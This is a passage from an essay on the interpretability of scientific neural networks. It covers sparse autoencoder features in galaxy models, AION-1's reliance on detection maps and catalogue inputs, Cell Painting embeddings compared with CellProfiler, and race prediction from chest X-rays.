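Over 64 features, the network that had never seen a label scored 0.523, against 0.296 for Zoobot, which was trained on labels. Only the first five PCA directions follow the expected pattern. Zoobot's first direction correlates at about 0.85 with the question of whether a galaxy is smooth, and the next few align with questions near the top of the question tree. The labels therefore seem to determine only a few of Zoobot's directions.

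Pure noise would also score a little above zero, because each feature gets 46 chances to match something. For a test set of n images, Wu and Walmsley estimate the noise score as

√(2 log(2 × 46) / (n − 1)),

and they give values of 0.041 for Zoobot and 0.007 for the masked autoencoder. Those values correspond to base-10 logarithms. The formula calls for natural logarithms, which give 0.062 and 0.011, still far below every score in the table. Noise is an easy control to beat, though. SAE features from untrained copies of the two networks would have been a harder one, since random language models also produce features that are easy to describe.

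### Most of the matches are with artefacts

Wu and Walmsley suspect that the masked autoencoder scores well because of flaws in the pictures. Its features fire mainly on artefacts such as saturated stars and ghosts (false images from stray light), and most of the labels that match its features strongly are the ones volunteers use to report a problem. Several of its leading PCA directions also pick out cosmic-ray hits. Artefacts are varied, can cover many pixels and are hard to reconstruct, so a network that must fill in missing pixels gains a lot by representing them. Zoobot gains less from doing so, because most of the votes it predicts are about the galaxy.

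The argument about instruments predicts this result, which resembles the one from IceCube, where the features that researchers could name mostly described the recording. The artefact features are legible because an astronomer can recognise a saturated star at once, but a high score here is little evidence that the network's concepts of galaxies are legible too.

Another possible explanation, which Wu and Walmsley mention in a footnote, is that training on labels may confine a network's activations to a few dimensions that separate the main classes, while reconstruction lets them spread over a wider range of concepts. One could test this by scoring both networks again without the artefact labels. Wu and Walmsley repeated the scoring without the first question of the tree, which barely changed the results (0.283 and 0.509), but they report no score without the artefact labels.

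The training target was also only one of several differences between the two networks.

| | Zoobot | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Volunteers' votes | Hidden patches of the image |
| Training images | Galaxies from five telescopes | Euclid images of galaxies, stars and artefacts |
| Architecture | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
| Activations per image | 640 | 384 |
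| Images in the test set | 2,378 | 76,061 |

The last row matters more than it seems to, because a correlation depends on how common the labelled thing is. A feature that fires on 90% of images with an artefact and 5% of the rest has a correlation of 0.85 with the artefact label if half the test images have artefacts, but only 0.36 if 1% do. The masked autoencoder's test set probably contains more artefacts than Zoobot's, as its training set did, and this alone could account for much of the gap.

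In a blog post with the same title, Wu (2025) warns that the two networks can't be compared directly because their datasets differ. *Re‑envisioning Galaxy Morphology with Sparse Autoencoders* (Raj, 2026), a summary for other astronomers, nevertheless presents the higher score as a sign that the image-trained network had to learn a broader set of features. It may well have, but the score isn't evidence of that, because the datasets differ.

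Wu and Walmsley do endorse the comparison between SAEs and PCA within each network. Across 64 directions, the SAE features matched the labels better than the PCA directions in both networks, and PCA directions beyond about the thirtieth matched none of the labels. This supports using SAEs to list candidate concepts, though matching known labels is the task at which their defenders expect them to be least useful.

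### Features that no volunteer was asked about

The five most active SAE features in Zoobot show two-armed spirals, ringed galaxies, spheroidal galaxies, elliptical galaxies, and a mixed group of galaxies with tidal debris, clumps or companions. The last group is varied, but Wu points out that debris, clumps and companions can all be signs of galaxies interacting or merging.

Other features correspond to concepts that astronomers know but that Zoobot wasn't trained to predict, because the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover them. One corresponds to dust lanes, the dark bands that cross some discs seen from the side, and another to elliptical galaxies with a bluer companion. A network trained on human labels can evidently learn concepts that aren't in the labels, at least when its inputs are pixels.

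The masked autoencoder had more freedom to form such concepts, and Wu expects that it did, but he found some of its features hard to interpret. This fits the idea that training on raw data leads to concepts that are harder to interpret. But his impression comes from casually looking at example images, and some of Zoobot's features are hard to interpret too.

A feature that no label predicts may be a new concept or a mixture of known ones, and a low score against the labels doesn't show which. In Zoobot, the average score falls from about 0.3 for the most general features to about 0.1 for the most specialised, and Wu and Walmsley note that either explanation is possible. They named each feature from the images that activated it most strongly, but didn't check the names on new galaxies or alter the features to see whether either network uses them. The dust-lane feature has therefore passed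 only part of the naming test and hasn't been tested for use.

Wu also raises a problem with the idea of one feature per concept. The Sérsic index, for example, is a number that describes how strongly a galaxy's light is concentrated. If galaxies with indices of 2.1 and 2.2 activated different features, the dictionary would need endless features for this one quantity. If they shared a feature, it wouldn't be clear where that feature should stop and the next begin.

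All these results describe the network trained on 3 million images. Walmsley has since replaced it in *Euclid Masked Autoencoder Demo* with one trained on 12 million, whose features may differ.

Decoding is a weaker test, but there is firmer evidence that a network can pass it without being trained on volunteers' labels. In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) froze their self-supervised foundation model and trained a small classifier on its activations, using about 8,000 galaxies in ten Galaxy Zoo classes. The best of three model sizes classified 87.2% of new galaxies correctly. The same procedure gave 89.6% with Zoobot, which had already been trained on some 300,000 labelled images, and 71.4% with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. Self-supervised training on astronomical data therefore makes the volunteers' categories fairly easy to decode, even if no single direction represents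 them.

### A model that receives pixels and catalogue entries

AION-1's 39 kinds of input include quantities that survey software computed from the images, although Parker and colleagues write of capturing physical insights "from raw data alone". These quantities include a galaxy's total brightness in each filter, its size, its ellipticity and a map of the objects that the software detected.

The detection map is heavily human-curated. A program called Tractor assigns each source in the image to one of five types and fits a smooth elliptical model to its light. The map shows each source as an ellipse on an empty background. The ellipse encloses half of the source's light and is filled with a constant that represents its type, so the map shows no detail within the galaxy.

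To combine such different inputs, AION-1 turns each into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. A brightness becomes one of 1,024 codes. An image of 96 × 96 pixels becomes 576 codes, one for each patch of 4 × 4 pixels. During training, the model receives some of an object's tokens and predicts others. When the target is a galaxy's brightness in one filter, the catalogue's brightness in the neighbouring filters is nearly enough to predict it, and a detection map from the same software also helps. The training objective does not penalise a model for relying on these easier clues.

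Encoding images for the model also discards a good deal of information. In his audit of AION-1, Kendiukhov found that patches containing part of a source use their codes so unevenly that the effective number is only about 28, compared with 934 for spectra. The common image codes represent successive levels of brightness, so information about a galaxy's shape survives only in how the codes are arranged across the grid. People chose this compression before the model was trained, and it makes the pixels a less informative input than they could have been.

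### The same pixels with a different map

In his main experiment, Kendiukhov left the pixels of 480 galaxy images unchanged and altered only the detection map. In one version he moved the map by 25 pixels, so that its central ellipse no longer lay over the galaxy. In another he replaced it with the real map of a different galaxy. He then recorded the model's estimates of several quantities.

Changing any input might disturb the estimates a little, so he needed a control. He moved the token for right ascension, a galaxy's east–west position on the sky, by 250 codes. This is a large change to an input that should be unrelated to a galaxy's brightness or distance. The table gives the size of each effect in units of the estimate's normal spread.

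| Quantity estimated | Map moved by 25 pixels | Another galaxy's map | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, g filter (blue-green) | 0.630 | 0.110 | 0.0004 |
| Brightness, z filter (near infrared) | 20.55 | 9.83 | 0.0047 |
| Size | 1.313 | 0.718 | 0.0025 |
| Ellipticity | 0.435 | 0.931 | 0.0036 |
| Redshift | 0.580 | 0.312 | 0.0028 |

The effects are 110 to 4,400 times those of the placebo. In a run with 240 galaxies, moving the map changed the estimated g-filter brightness of the typical galaxy by 79%, and the median estimate fell from 6.71 to 1.55 in the survey's units, even though all the light was still in the picture. For every property except ellipticity, putting the map in the wrong place harmed the estimates more than giving it the wrong shape.

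#### A gate

Two mechanisms could explain the fall in brightness. The model might add up the light inside the map's central ellipse, as astronomers do when they measure brightness within an aperture. Or it might use the map to check whether a source is present at the centre, and give a low brightness whenever the map doesn't show one.

Shrinking the ellipses by 5 pixels made the estimate collapse, while expanding them by 10 hardly changed it, even though larger ellipses enclose more light. Across nine kinds of edit, the change in brightness correlated better with how much of the centre the map covered (0.47) than with how much light it enclosed (0.30). Neither correlation is strong, so the gate only approximately describes what the model does.

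Overlapping galaxies provided a cleaner test. The survey software had already divided the light between them, so Kendiukhov could compare a map of the central galaxy alone with one that included its neighbours. If the model added up the light inside the map, each extra unit of neighbouring light would raise the estimate by about one unit. In 322 badly blended systems, each extra unit changed the estimate by −0.006 units. The model was right not to count the neighbours, since the catalogue brightness refers only to the central galaxy, but a model that measures light within the map would be unlikely to produce this result.

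The gate also corresponds partly to a direction in the model's activations. In a run separate from his test of 15 dictionaries, Kendiukhov steered the model along the difference between its average activations with correct and displaced maps. This reversed 46% of the collapse, compared with 5% for a random direction. When he doubled the steering strength, recovery rose to 89%, but the random direction then reached 66%, so the higher figure is weak evidence that this particular direction matters. The remaining variation was spread over more than 20 dimensions. In the dictionary test, most of the directions he built by combining SAE features gave less control than the difference of averages.

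The gate is fairly legible by most standards. An astronomer can say what it represents, a direction carries much of it, and changing that direction changes the output as the gate's name predicts. But relying on the gate is a mistake whenever Tractor has missed the galaxy. An auditor who found a direction for "source present" could easily conclude that the model had learned to find galaxies in images, when it had largely learned to read Tractor's output. Telling these apart requires changing the map and the pixels separately.

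### Wrong brightnesses and wrong images

The reliance on curated inputs isn't peculiar to the detection map. Kendiukhov asked the model for a galaxy's brightness in the g filter and varied what else it received. He measured errors in magnitudes, the astronomers' logarithmic scale:

error = 2.5 |log₁₀(estimate / catalogue value)|.

| Inputs | Error in magnitudes |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.067 |
| Image and correct brightness in three other filters | 0.034 |
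| Image and wrong brightness in those filters | 0.621 |
| Image and correct detection map | 0.069 |
| Image and wrong detection map | 0.168 |

Without catalogue values, the model's error is 0.067 magnitudes, or about 6% in brightness. A galaxy's brightness in one filter is evidence about its brightness in another, so the model should use the catalogue values when they are correct, and doing so halves the error. An astronomer who noticed that the values contradicted the image would check the image again, but in that case the model's error rises to 0.62 magnitudes, a factor of 1.8 in brightness and about nine times its error without catalogue values.

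Kendiukhov repeated the test, giving another galaxy's detection map to a larger version of the model with 860 million adjustable numbers instead of 314 million. The wrong map shifted the brightness estimate by 0.237 magnitudes, up from 0.147 in the smaller model, and the shift in redshift grew by about a third. The greater capacity did not make the model rely more on the pixels and less on the map, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

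He sums up the behaviour as a preference for catalogue data over pixels. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) report a result that complicates this in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They froze AION-1 and trained a small network to predict redshift from its activations. R² was 0.869 with catalogue brightnesses alone and 0.931 with images added. When they kept each galaxy's correct brightnesses but gave the model another galaxy's image, R² fell to −0.13, far worse than with no image.

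AION-1 seems to combine whatever inputs it receives as if all of them were true. If it simply relied mainly on the catalogue, a wrong image would have done little harm. The two experiments aren't quite equivalent, because Zhang and colleagues added a prediction network trained only on matching images and brightnesses, while Kendiukhov used the model's own predictions. Still, both suggest that the model fails to detect conflicts between its inputs. This is unsurprising, because its training data contained few serious contradictions between an image and its catalogue entry.

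#### What a spectrum changes

Adding a spectrum makes the model depend much less on the map for some quantities. When Kendiukhov also supplied a spectrum, the effect of another galaxy's map on redshift fell about a hundredfold, from 0.312 to 0.003. The effect on brightness in the z filter fell threefold, and the effect on ellipticity hardly changed (0.931 and 0.895). This makes sense because a spectrum gives a galaxy's redshift precisely but contains little information about its shape.

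The model predicts redshift from a spectrum using many of the same lines as astronomers, which is one of the more encouraging results for legibility. Kendiukhov hid short stretches of the spectrum, measured how much the redshift prediction changed, and aligned the results by the wavelength at which the galaxy emitted the light. The largest effect came from around the bright hydrogen line Hα, followed by well-known magnesium, sodium and calcium features. Training didn't specify these lines, but the redshifts the model learned to predict came from survey software that uses them.

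AION-1 handles missing inputs much better than false ones. Hiding the Hα line widened the model's predicted range of redshifts, as it should when evidence is missing. A wrong detection map did not widen the range, so the model gave a wrong answer without indicating any added uncertainty.

### What the gate costs, and how to avoid it

Cosmologists often estimate redshifts from images and brightnesses because taking a spectrum of every galaxy would be too slow. They sort galaxies into bins by redshift and need to know each bin's average redshift accurately. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but errors in the same direction shift it. One of the main analyses planned for the LSST sky survey requires the average to be within 0.003(1 + z) of the true value, which is 0.00375 at a redshift of z = 0.25.

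Kendiukhov checked 5,000 real detection maps to find out how often they fail. In 184 of them (3.68%), no ellipse covered the target. He then took 960 other galaxies, gave 3.68% of them a copy of one of the failed maps, and measured how far the average redshift in each of four bins moved. He repeated this 40 times with different galaxies affected.

In the typical run, the worst bin moved by 0.71 times the permitted error, and in 12 of the 40 runs it moved by more than the permitted error. When he also shifted the other maps by distances found in real data, the worst bin moved by 8.3 times the permitted error. This is an upper bound, because some of those distances reflect lopsided galaxies rather than mistakes. Adding spectra reduced even the worst case to 0.37 times the permitted error.

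These estimates depend on how a failure is represented. Kendiukhov first considered using a blank map, which would have raised the error to 2.7 times the limit, but none of the 184 real failures was blank. The software had usually marked something nearby. Faint galaxies were also up to 20 times more likely to be missed than bright ones, and accounting for this raised the typical error to 0.88 of the limit, a change well within the variation between runs. The galaxies were fairly near and bright, so the error could be quite different for the more distant ones in LSST.

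The problem with the detection map can be fixed by leaving it out. Without it, the brightness error was 0.067 magnitudes instead of 0.069, and the redshift estimates improved slightly. Replacing the map with a generic disc raised the error to 0.22. Leaving out the catalogue brightnesses would remove their risks too, but correct ones halve the error. A user who keeps them would have to check the catalogue against the image before trusting the combination.

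### The readable part and the part that matters

The map experiments mostly test AION-1 without examining its internals. Zhang and colleagues looked inside the model for the parts that make images useful for predicting redshift. They first found that images improve predictions most for galaxies that tend to be either spread out on the sky or dusty. Dust dims and reddens a galaxy's light, which makes brightness in a few filters a poorer guide to its distance.

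They then narrowed the search to the first of the model's twelve blocks. Replacing only this block's contribution with the one from a mismatched image cut R² from 0.931 to −0.11. In a run with the mismatched image, restoring only this block's correct contribution brought R² back to 0.931. No other block had both effects. The first block has twelve attention heads, two of which are almost exact opposites.

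| | Head 1 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for spatial extent (R²) | 0.767, best of 12 | 0.448, worst of 12 |
| Linear probe for redshift (R²) | 0.697, best of 12 | 0.570, near the middle |
| Linear probe for dust (R²) | 0.193 | 0.264, best of 12 |
| Fall in redshift R² when switched off | 0.0005 | 0.052 |

Head 1 seems easy to interpret but appears to have little effect on the model's prediction. Its output gives the best linear estimate of how spread out a galaxy is, its attention goes mostly to the bright parts of the image, and its main direction follows distance from the centre. Switching it off barely changes the prediction, and neither does replacing its output for an extended galaxy with its output for a compact one at the same redshift.

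The model uses spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556, and the loss was greatest for the most extended galaxies. The information is spread over many heads, and a probe on the eleven heads other than Head 1 recovers it with an R² of 0.771, as well as a probe on Head 1 alone. Even after they erased the linear direction for extent from the first block's output, the next block's attention layer made it decodable again. Relying on probes would have led a researcher to pick the wrong head, and switching off that head would have wrongly suggested that extent doesn't matter.

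Without Head 3, by contrast, the model loses most of the benefit of images. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, R² drops from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 from catalogue brightnesses alone. When the other eleven heads in the block are fixed at their average outputs, so that only Head 3 responds to the individual galaxy, R² is still 0.928.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't work out what Head 3 computes. They tested whether it measures dust or other physical properties, corrects for dust in the Milky Way, follows a known break in galaxy spectra as it shifts with redshift, maps colour across the image, or reconciles the image with the catalogue. The evidence supported none of these. For instance, if Head 3 reconciled conflicting inputs, removing it should harm performance most where image and catalogue disagree, but it did less harm there. A probe given the head's output along with the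 activations from catalogue brightnesses closed only 5% of the gap to the full model, so the output contained little of the missing redshift information in a form that the probe could read.

Head 3 is a clearer example of something the model uses but researchers have not been able to name than the fourth direction in the quark–gluon tagger or the sensitive direction in PolarBERT, because its effect is large and appears across the whole sample. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether it computes something astronomers have no concept for or something their methods failed to recognise. Later parts of the model might also turn its output into a familiar quantity. Zhang and colleagues searched for other attention heads that pass on its effect and found no major one, but they did not search the model's other layers.

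About a quarter of the attention from Head 3's image positions goes to the nine catalogue tokens, mainly to brightnesses in red and infrared light. Its computation therefore combines the pixels with numbers that people defined, so Head 3 is not a clear example of an alien concept learned from raw pixels. The same computation might not be useful to a model trained on only one kind of input.

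## What can be read in models of microscope and medical images?

Zhang and colleagues had a list of physical properties to check Head 3 against, which biologists who study treated cells often lack. A network may be able to tell from an image which drug the cells received, even though nobody can describe what the drug changed. In a more extreme case, networks can predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays, and radiologists can't see how.

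### Two descriptions of the same cells

Cell Painting is a staining method that makes different parts of a cell show up in different channels of a microscope image. The five standard channels show the DNA in the nucleus, RNA, the mitochondria, the endoplasmic reticulum (where the cell makes and processes many of its proteins), and the cell's skeleton together with its outer membrane. Each well on a plate gets one treatment, such as a drug or the disabling of a gene, and an automated microscope photographs the cells.

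For over a decade, the standard way to summarise images of cells has been CellProfiler, a program that outlines each cell and measures quantities that experts chose. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark of methods for summarising cell images, lists these quantities as size, shape, texture and the distribution of brightness. Each measurement has a name, but some names, such as "Zernike coefficient" (part of a mathematical description of shape), won't help many biologists picture the cell.

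The newer method is to train a neural network on the images and describe each image by the network's activations, often several hundred numbers, which biologists call an embedding. The network needs no cell outlines or chosen measurements, and its numbers have no names. CellProfiler and the network start from the same images, so they provide a fairly clean comparison of a hand-made description with a learned one. But CellProfiler isn't a trained model, so the comparison doesn't show what training on curated representations does to a network.

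### Which description identifies treatments better?

The usual test takes one well and ranks the others by similarity to it. If the description is good, wells with the same treatment rank first. The score is the average of the precision at each correct match. If the only two matching wells rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 0.75. The average of these scores over many wells is the mean average precision (mAP).

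In *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning*, Abdelmoula, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained networks on about 1.77 million images of cells treated with 119,876 compounds. They tested the networks on 302 other compounds, counting a compound as recovered if its mean average precision (mAP) was at least 0.75. In a second test, on breast cancer cells, they predicted how a drug works from the most similar treatment with a different compound.

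| Description | Compounds recovered, of 302 | Drug mechanisms correct |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 53 | 68.9% |
| iTPN | 107 | 79.6% |
| CellProfiler | 90 | 90% |
| DINO | 128 | 86.4% |
| DINOv2 | 129 | 91.3% |

All four networks learned from unlabeled images, but with different training objectives. The masked autoencoder and iTPN fill in hidden patches. DINO learns to give matching descriptions to different, altered crops of the same image, and DINOv2 combines the two approaches. The objective mattered more than whether the descriptions were learned or hand-made, since CellProfiler falls between the best and worst networks in both tests. In the second test, DINOv2 leads by one or two of 103 treatments.

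The best networks also seem to find most of what CellProfiler finds. DINO and DINOv2 together recovered 87 of the 90 compounds that CellProfiler did. On another collection of 2,464 compounds, they improved the mAP for drug mechanisms by 31–37% over CellProfiler, but from a very low base. Averaged over the sites and cell types, mAP rose from about 2.4% to 3.2–3.3%.

Other comparisons are closer or favor CellProfiler on some tasks. *SubCell* reports that its microscopy model, also called SubCell, clearly beat CellProfiler at matching wells with the same compound but had a smaller lead at identifying mechanisms. *Cell Painting for cytotoxicity and mode-of-action analysis in primary human hepatocytes* found that DINO and CellProfiler performed very similarly in liver cells, with DINO's AUC 0.02 higher on one group of toxicity tests and no significant difference elsewhere. A review, *Progress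 and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), describes a comparison in which CellProfiler was better than DINO at classifying how cells die, while DINO was better at capturing differences between individual cells.

Networks with equal scores may have learned different things. *Retrieval-Based Evaluation of Cell Painting Feature Spaces Reveals Differences* (Kuznetsova, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2026) compares three pretrained networks on a single plate with 43 pairs of drugs, each pair sharing a mechanism. After correction for multiple tests, each network recovered four mechanisms. Together they recovered seven, only two of which were common to all three networks. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a weak signal can fall just above the threshold in one network and just below it in another.

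### Putting the learned description into CellProfiler's terms

If an embedding is mostly a rearrangement of familiar measurements, a linear formula should recover those measurements from it. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (Treis, Moshkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 1,400 CellProfiler-type measurements and three networks, on three sets of images. The formulas were fitted on some batches of experiments and tested on another batch.

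The typical correlation between predicted and true values was moderate at best, with a highest median of 0.546, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation. Brightness and texture were the easiest to recover, with median correlations of 0.28 to 0.68. Measures of shape had medians of only 0.02 to 0.34, although shape is probably what a biologist would find easiest to describe.

The networks may still represent shape. A linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear way, and Treis and colleagues had first compressed each embedding to 50 numbers. They had also fine-tuned the networks to match images with treatments, a task in which shape may not help much. Abdelmoula and colleagues got a different result when they used embeddings of small patches instead of whole images. Grouping similar patches picked out the nucleus, and with DINOv2 the area of the resulting region had a correlation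 above 0.8 with the true area. Evidently, a network's patch embeddings can show where the nucleus is even when a linear probe can't read its size from the whole-image embedding.

#### What lies outside the cell

Treis and colleagues also blacked out everything around the central cell and retrained the networks on the edited images. In the RxRx1 dataset, this cut DINO's mAP for matching treatments from 0.756 to 0.251, so much of what the network used lay outside the cell. The effect was small in JUMP-CP, where several laboratories had randomised the layout of their plates.

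Removing the surroundings made the CellProfiler measurements easier to recover in two of the three datasets. For one network, the median correlation rose from 0.311 to 0.432. The surroundings therefore help identify treatments but don't seem to help describe the cell itself.

Treis and colleagues suspect that the surroundings mostly reveal the batch or the plate, and they conclude that this information doesn't transfer to new batches. Their figures are hard to reconcile with this. For SubCell on a third dataset, blacking out the surroundings lowered mAP only from 0.760 to 0.716. A second test took wells from a batch left out of training and looked for the same treatment among the ten most similar wells in other batches. There, blacking out the surroundings lowered the success rate from 0.313 to 0.100. If the surroundings were useful only within a batch, the full images should have lost their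 advantage in the second test, but it grew instead.

The surroundings may carry real biology, such as a treatment making cells spread out or clump together, or an artefact that repeats from batch to batch. Simple explanations are worth checking either way, because earlier work cited by Treis and colleagues found that cell counts alone can predict drug activity well above chance. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) compares networks with baselines built on such shortcuts, but it relies mainly on whether their predictions agree, and agreement can't establish that a network uses the shortcut.

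### A dictionary for cell images

Recovering known measurements can't reveal concepts that CellProfiler lacks. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2025, first posted in December 2024), Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues looked for such concepts by splitting a microscopy model's activations into a large dictionary of candidates.

The larger of Donhauser and colleagues' two models is a masked autoencoder with 1.9 billion parameters. It takes a six-channel image of 256 × 256 pixels, cut into 1,024 patches. At an intermediate layer, the model has 1,664 activations for each patch, which the researchers averaged over the patches.

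#### Whitening with untreated cells

A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations accurately will use most of its entries to represent whatever varies most. In cells, this is often variation that is present with or without treatment, such as how far each cell is from dividing. Donhauser and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations so that untreated cells vary equally in every direction.

Suppose the activations for untreated cells have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and a treatment shifts the average by 5 along the first and 3 along the second. Before whitening, the first shift is larger. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the shifts into 0.5 and 3, so the second is now larger. The full method, PCA whitening, also rotates the activations so that the directions are uncorrelated in untreated cells.

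This step doesn't require anyone to name the concepts, but it does use the experimenters' knowledge of which wells they left untreated. Donhauser and colleagues call this weak supervision. The step also makes the dictionary less likely to contain concepts that matter mainly in healthy, untreated cells.

#### Choosing features in rounds

A TopK sparse autoencoder scores every feature in its dictionary at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Donhauser and colleagues developed an alternative, Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL), which selects features in rounds. Each round picks the five features that best match the activations, finds the amounts that fit best, and subtracts the result, leaving the remainder for the next round. After 20 rounds, ICFL has used at most 100 of 8,192 features. Training then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error.

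A small example shows why subtraction helps. Suppose a dictionary has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 1). The three scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so a method that keeps the top two picks the first and third directions, which overlap. ICFL, picking one direction per round, takes the first and subtracts (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1), an exact match for the second direction.

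ICFL features matched the labels better than the TopK autoencoder's, but the autoencoder was a weak baseline. With whitening, 8,026 of its 8,192 features almost never fired, compared with 341 for ICFL.

#### What the features recovered

Donhauser and colleagues tested both the original activations and the dictionary on five sets of labels. They scored a feature's selectivity for a label by subtracting how often it fires on images without the label from how often it fires on images with it. A feature that fires on 60% of images of one cell type and 10% of all other images scores 0.5 for that cell type.

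| Label | Classes | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy of a linear probe on the original activations | Features with selectivity above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 4.3% | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 0.1% | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene knocked out with CRISPR | 5 | 20% | 94.6% | 2 |
| Group of related genes knocked out | 39 | 2.6% | 32.1% | 37 |

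Small interfering RNA (siRNA) suppresses a gene by destroying its messenger RNA, and CRISPR cuts the gene itself. The five CRISPR knockouts change the cells strongly. A probe identifies them 94.6% of the time, yet only two features are even moderately selective for any of them. This apparent split between the decoding test and the single-direction test comes from an uneven comparison. The probe used an average over 36 crops from each well, whereas the selectivity scores came from one crop, which might contain few affected cells.

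The batch row shows that features can also reflect the instrument and the day of the experiment. Some, for example, responded to light leaks.

Donhauser and colleagues then fitted probes to the activations reconstructed from the dictionary. Accuracy was almost the same as with the original activations for cell type, batch and the five strong knockouts, but it fell noticeably for the siRNA treatments and the gene groups. The dictionary therefore loses some of the network's information about subtle changes. It might need to be larger or better trained, or the missing information might not be encoded linearly.

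#### Reading one feature closely

One feature tracked knockouts of genes for adherens junctions, the structures that stick neighbouring cells together. The images that matched it best mostly showed small, bright, isolated cells, which makes sense for cells that can no longer stick together.

CRISPR misses some cells, so these images also contained a few that looked normal. In five of the images, an expert marked 31 of 124 cells as normal-looking. A map of where the image matched the feature was dark over 27 of the 31 and bright over all 93 affected cells. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose it from the images that fitted the feature best, but the test goes further than looking at examples because the feature's name predicted which individual cells would match.

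Other features were harder to describe. One linked to *TSC2*, a gene that helps control cell size, matched the parts of the image without cells. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that it tracks the lack of cells in the well. That concept is easy to understand once someone has proposed it, but a biologist who looked only at the cells would miss it. This interpretation also fits the evidence from Treis and colleagues that the surroundings matter.

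None of these tests shows that the model uses the features, because nobody altered them and checked whether the output changed. Before reconstructing the image, the model reduces its 1,664 numbers to 512, which discards everything in the other 1,152 dimensions. Linear probes identified genetic treatments as well from the discarded part as from the full activations, but did worse with the part the model keeps than with 512 dimensions picked at random. Donhauser and colleagues take this as a sign that the biological concepts are for internal processing, which may be right, but probes alone can't confirm it.

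#### Against CellProfiler

For each siRNA treatment in a subset of the data, Donhauser and colleagues compared the most selective ICFL feature with the most selective of 964 CellProfiler measurements. The ICFL features were nearly as selective, and the two sets of selectivity scores had a correlation of 0.71, so treatments that were easy to pick out with one method were usually easy to pick out with the other.

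The set-up probably favoured ICFL, which had more than eight times as many features from which to pick the best. To even out the number of active features, the researchers counted a CellProfiler measurement as active only at extreme values, so that about 100 were active at a time, but CellProfiler did best with about 300. They describe the ICFL features as comparable in interpretability to hand-made ones, but the scores support the narrower conclusion that single features of the two kinds are similarly good at separating treatments. A feature that fires for one siRNA treatment can be labelled with that treatment, but a biologist still has to work out what changed in the cell.

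### Can a dictionary find concepts that researchers hold back?

A search for unknown concepts is hard to score because nobody has the answers. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by hiding known concepts from the method and checking whether it finds them. The study used ordinary photographs and a general-purpose image network, DINOv3, so its results are more about the search method than about instrument data.

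They first trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on activations from one collection of photographs, then tested them on another collection in which people had outlined 151 kinds of object and surface. For each kind, they picked the feature that best identified the patches showing it, and counted the kind as found if that feature's average precision was at least 0.3.

| Method | Share of kinds found |
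|---|---|
| Grouping patches into 16,384 clusters | 2.6% |
| PCA | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 26.4% |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 57.6% |

The best version also trained nested dictionaries of different sizes, which helps keep some features general. It still missed over 40% of the kinds, even when judged by a fairly lenient standard.

Beattie and colleagues also repeated the test on Perception Encoder, a network that learned by matching images to text, and the share found dropped to 9.2%. They suggest that learning from images alone gives activations that are easier to split into concepts. The comparison of the two Euclid networks gave a similar result. However, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder differ in much more than their use of text, and the paper that introduced Perception Encoder reports that the network's best representations are not in its final layer.

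In a second test, a dictionary trained on 56,300 pictures of fish found seven of ten body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. Parts that took up more of the images were easier to find. This is a limitation because scientists often hope to discover rare structures.

#### Butterflies that look alike

The third test was closer to actual research. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look almost the same, and each region has its own matching pair of subspecies. Biologists have spent decades finding the small differences. Beattie and colleagues trained dictionaries on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and ranked the features by how well each separated the members of a pair:

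selectivity = 2 |AUC − 0.5|,

where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The labels told the ranking which subspecies each butterfly belonged to, but not where to look on the wing.

For all three pairs, the top feature corresponded to a known diagnostic trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Among the top five features for each pair, 60–100% corresponded to such traits. One feature also revealed a labelling error, because the image labelled *H. melpomene* that activated it most actually showed *H. erato*.

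An expert who co-wrote the paper judged the matches, and the paper doesn't compare the results with features from an untrained network. Biologists already knew every matched trait. The features that matched no known trait would be the interesting ones for discovery, but they could equally reflect differences in lighting or in how someone mounted the specimens. Beattie and colleagues say that finding something new remains future work.

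### Race in chest X-rays

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report that as few as ten SAE features recovered up to 87.8% of a medical model's performance on later tasks, and that a language model could describe specific concepts the features represent. These results are encouraging, but 87.8% is the best case, and automatic descriptions can also look good for features from random networks, as Heap and colleagues found with text.

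The best-known warning comes from an older paper, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict the race recorded for each patient. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals. Radiologists can't predict race from X-rays. The obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the pattern of disease gave 0.61. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

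Race was therefore almost perfectly decodable from the images without being legible. The label comes from the patient's records, so it names a group of people rather than a pattern in the image. A radiologist who learns that a network has detected "race" still can't point to it in the next X-ray, which is what the naming test requires. The siRNA treatments are similar, since a probe can often identify which gene was silenced even though nobody can describe the effect.

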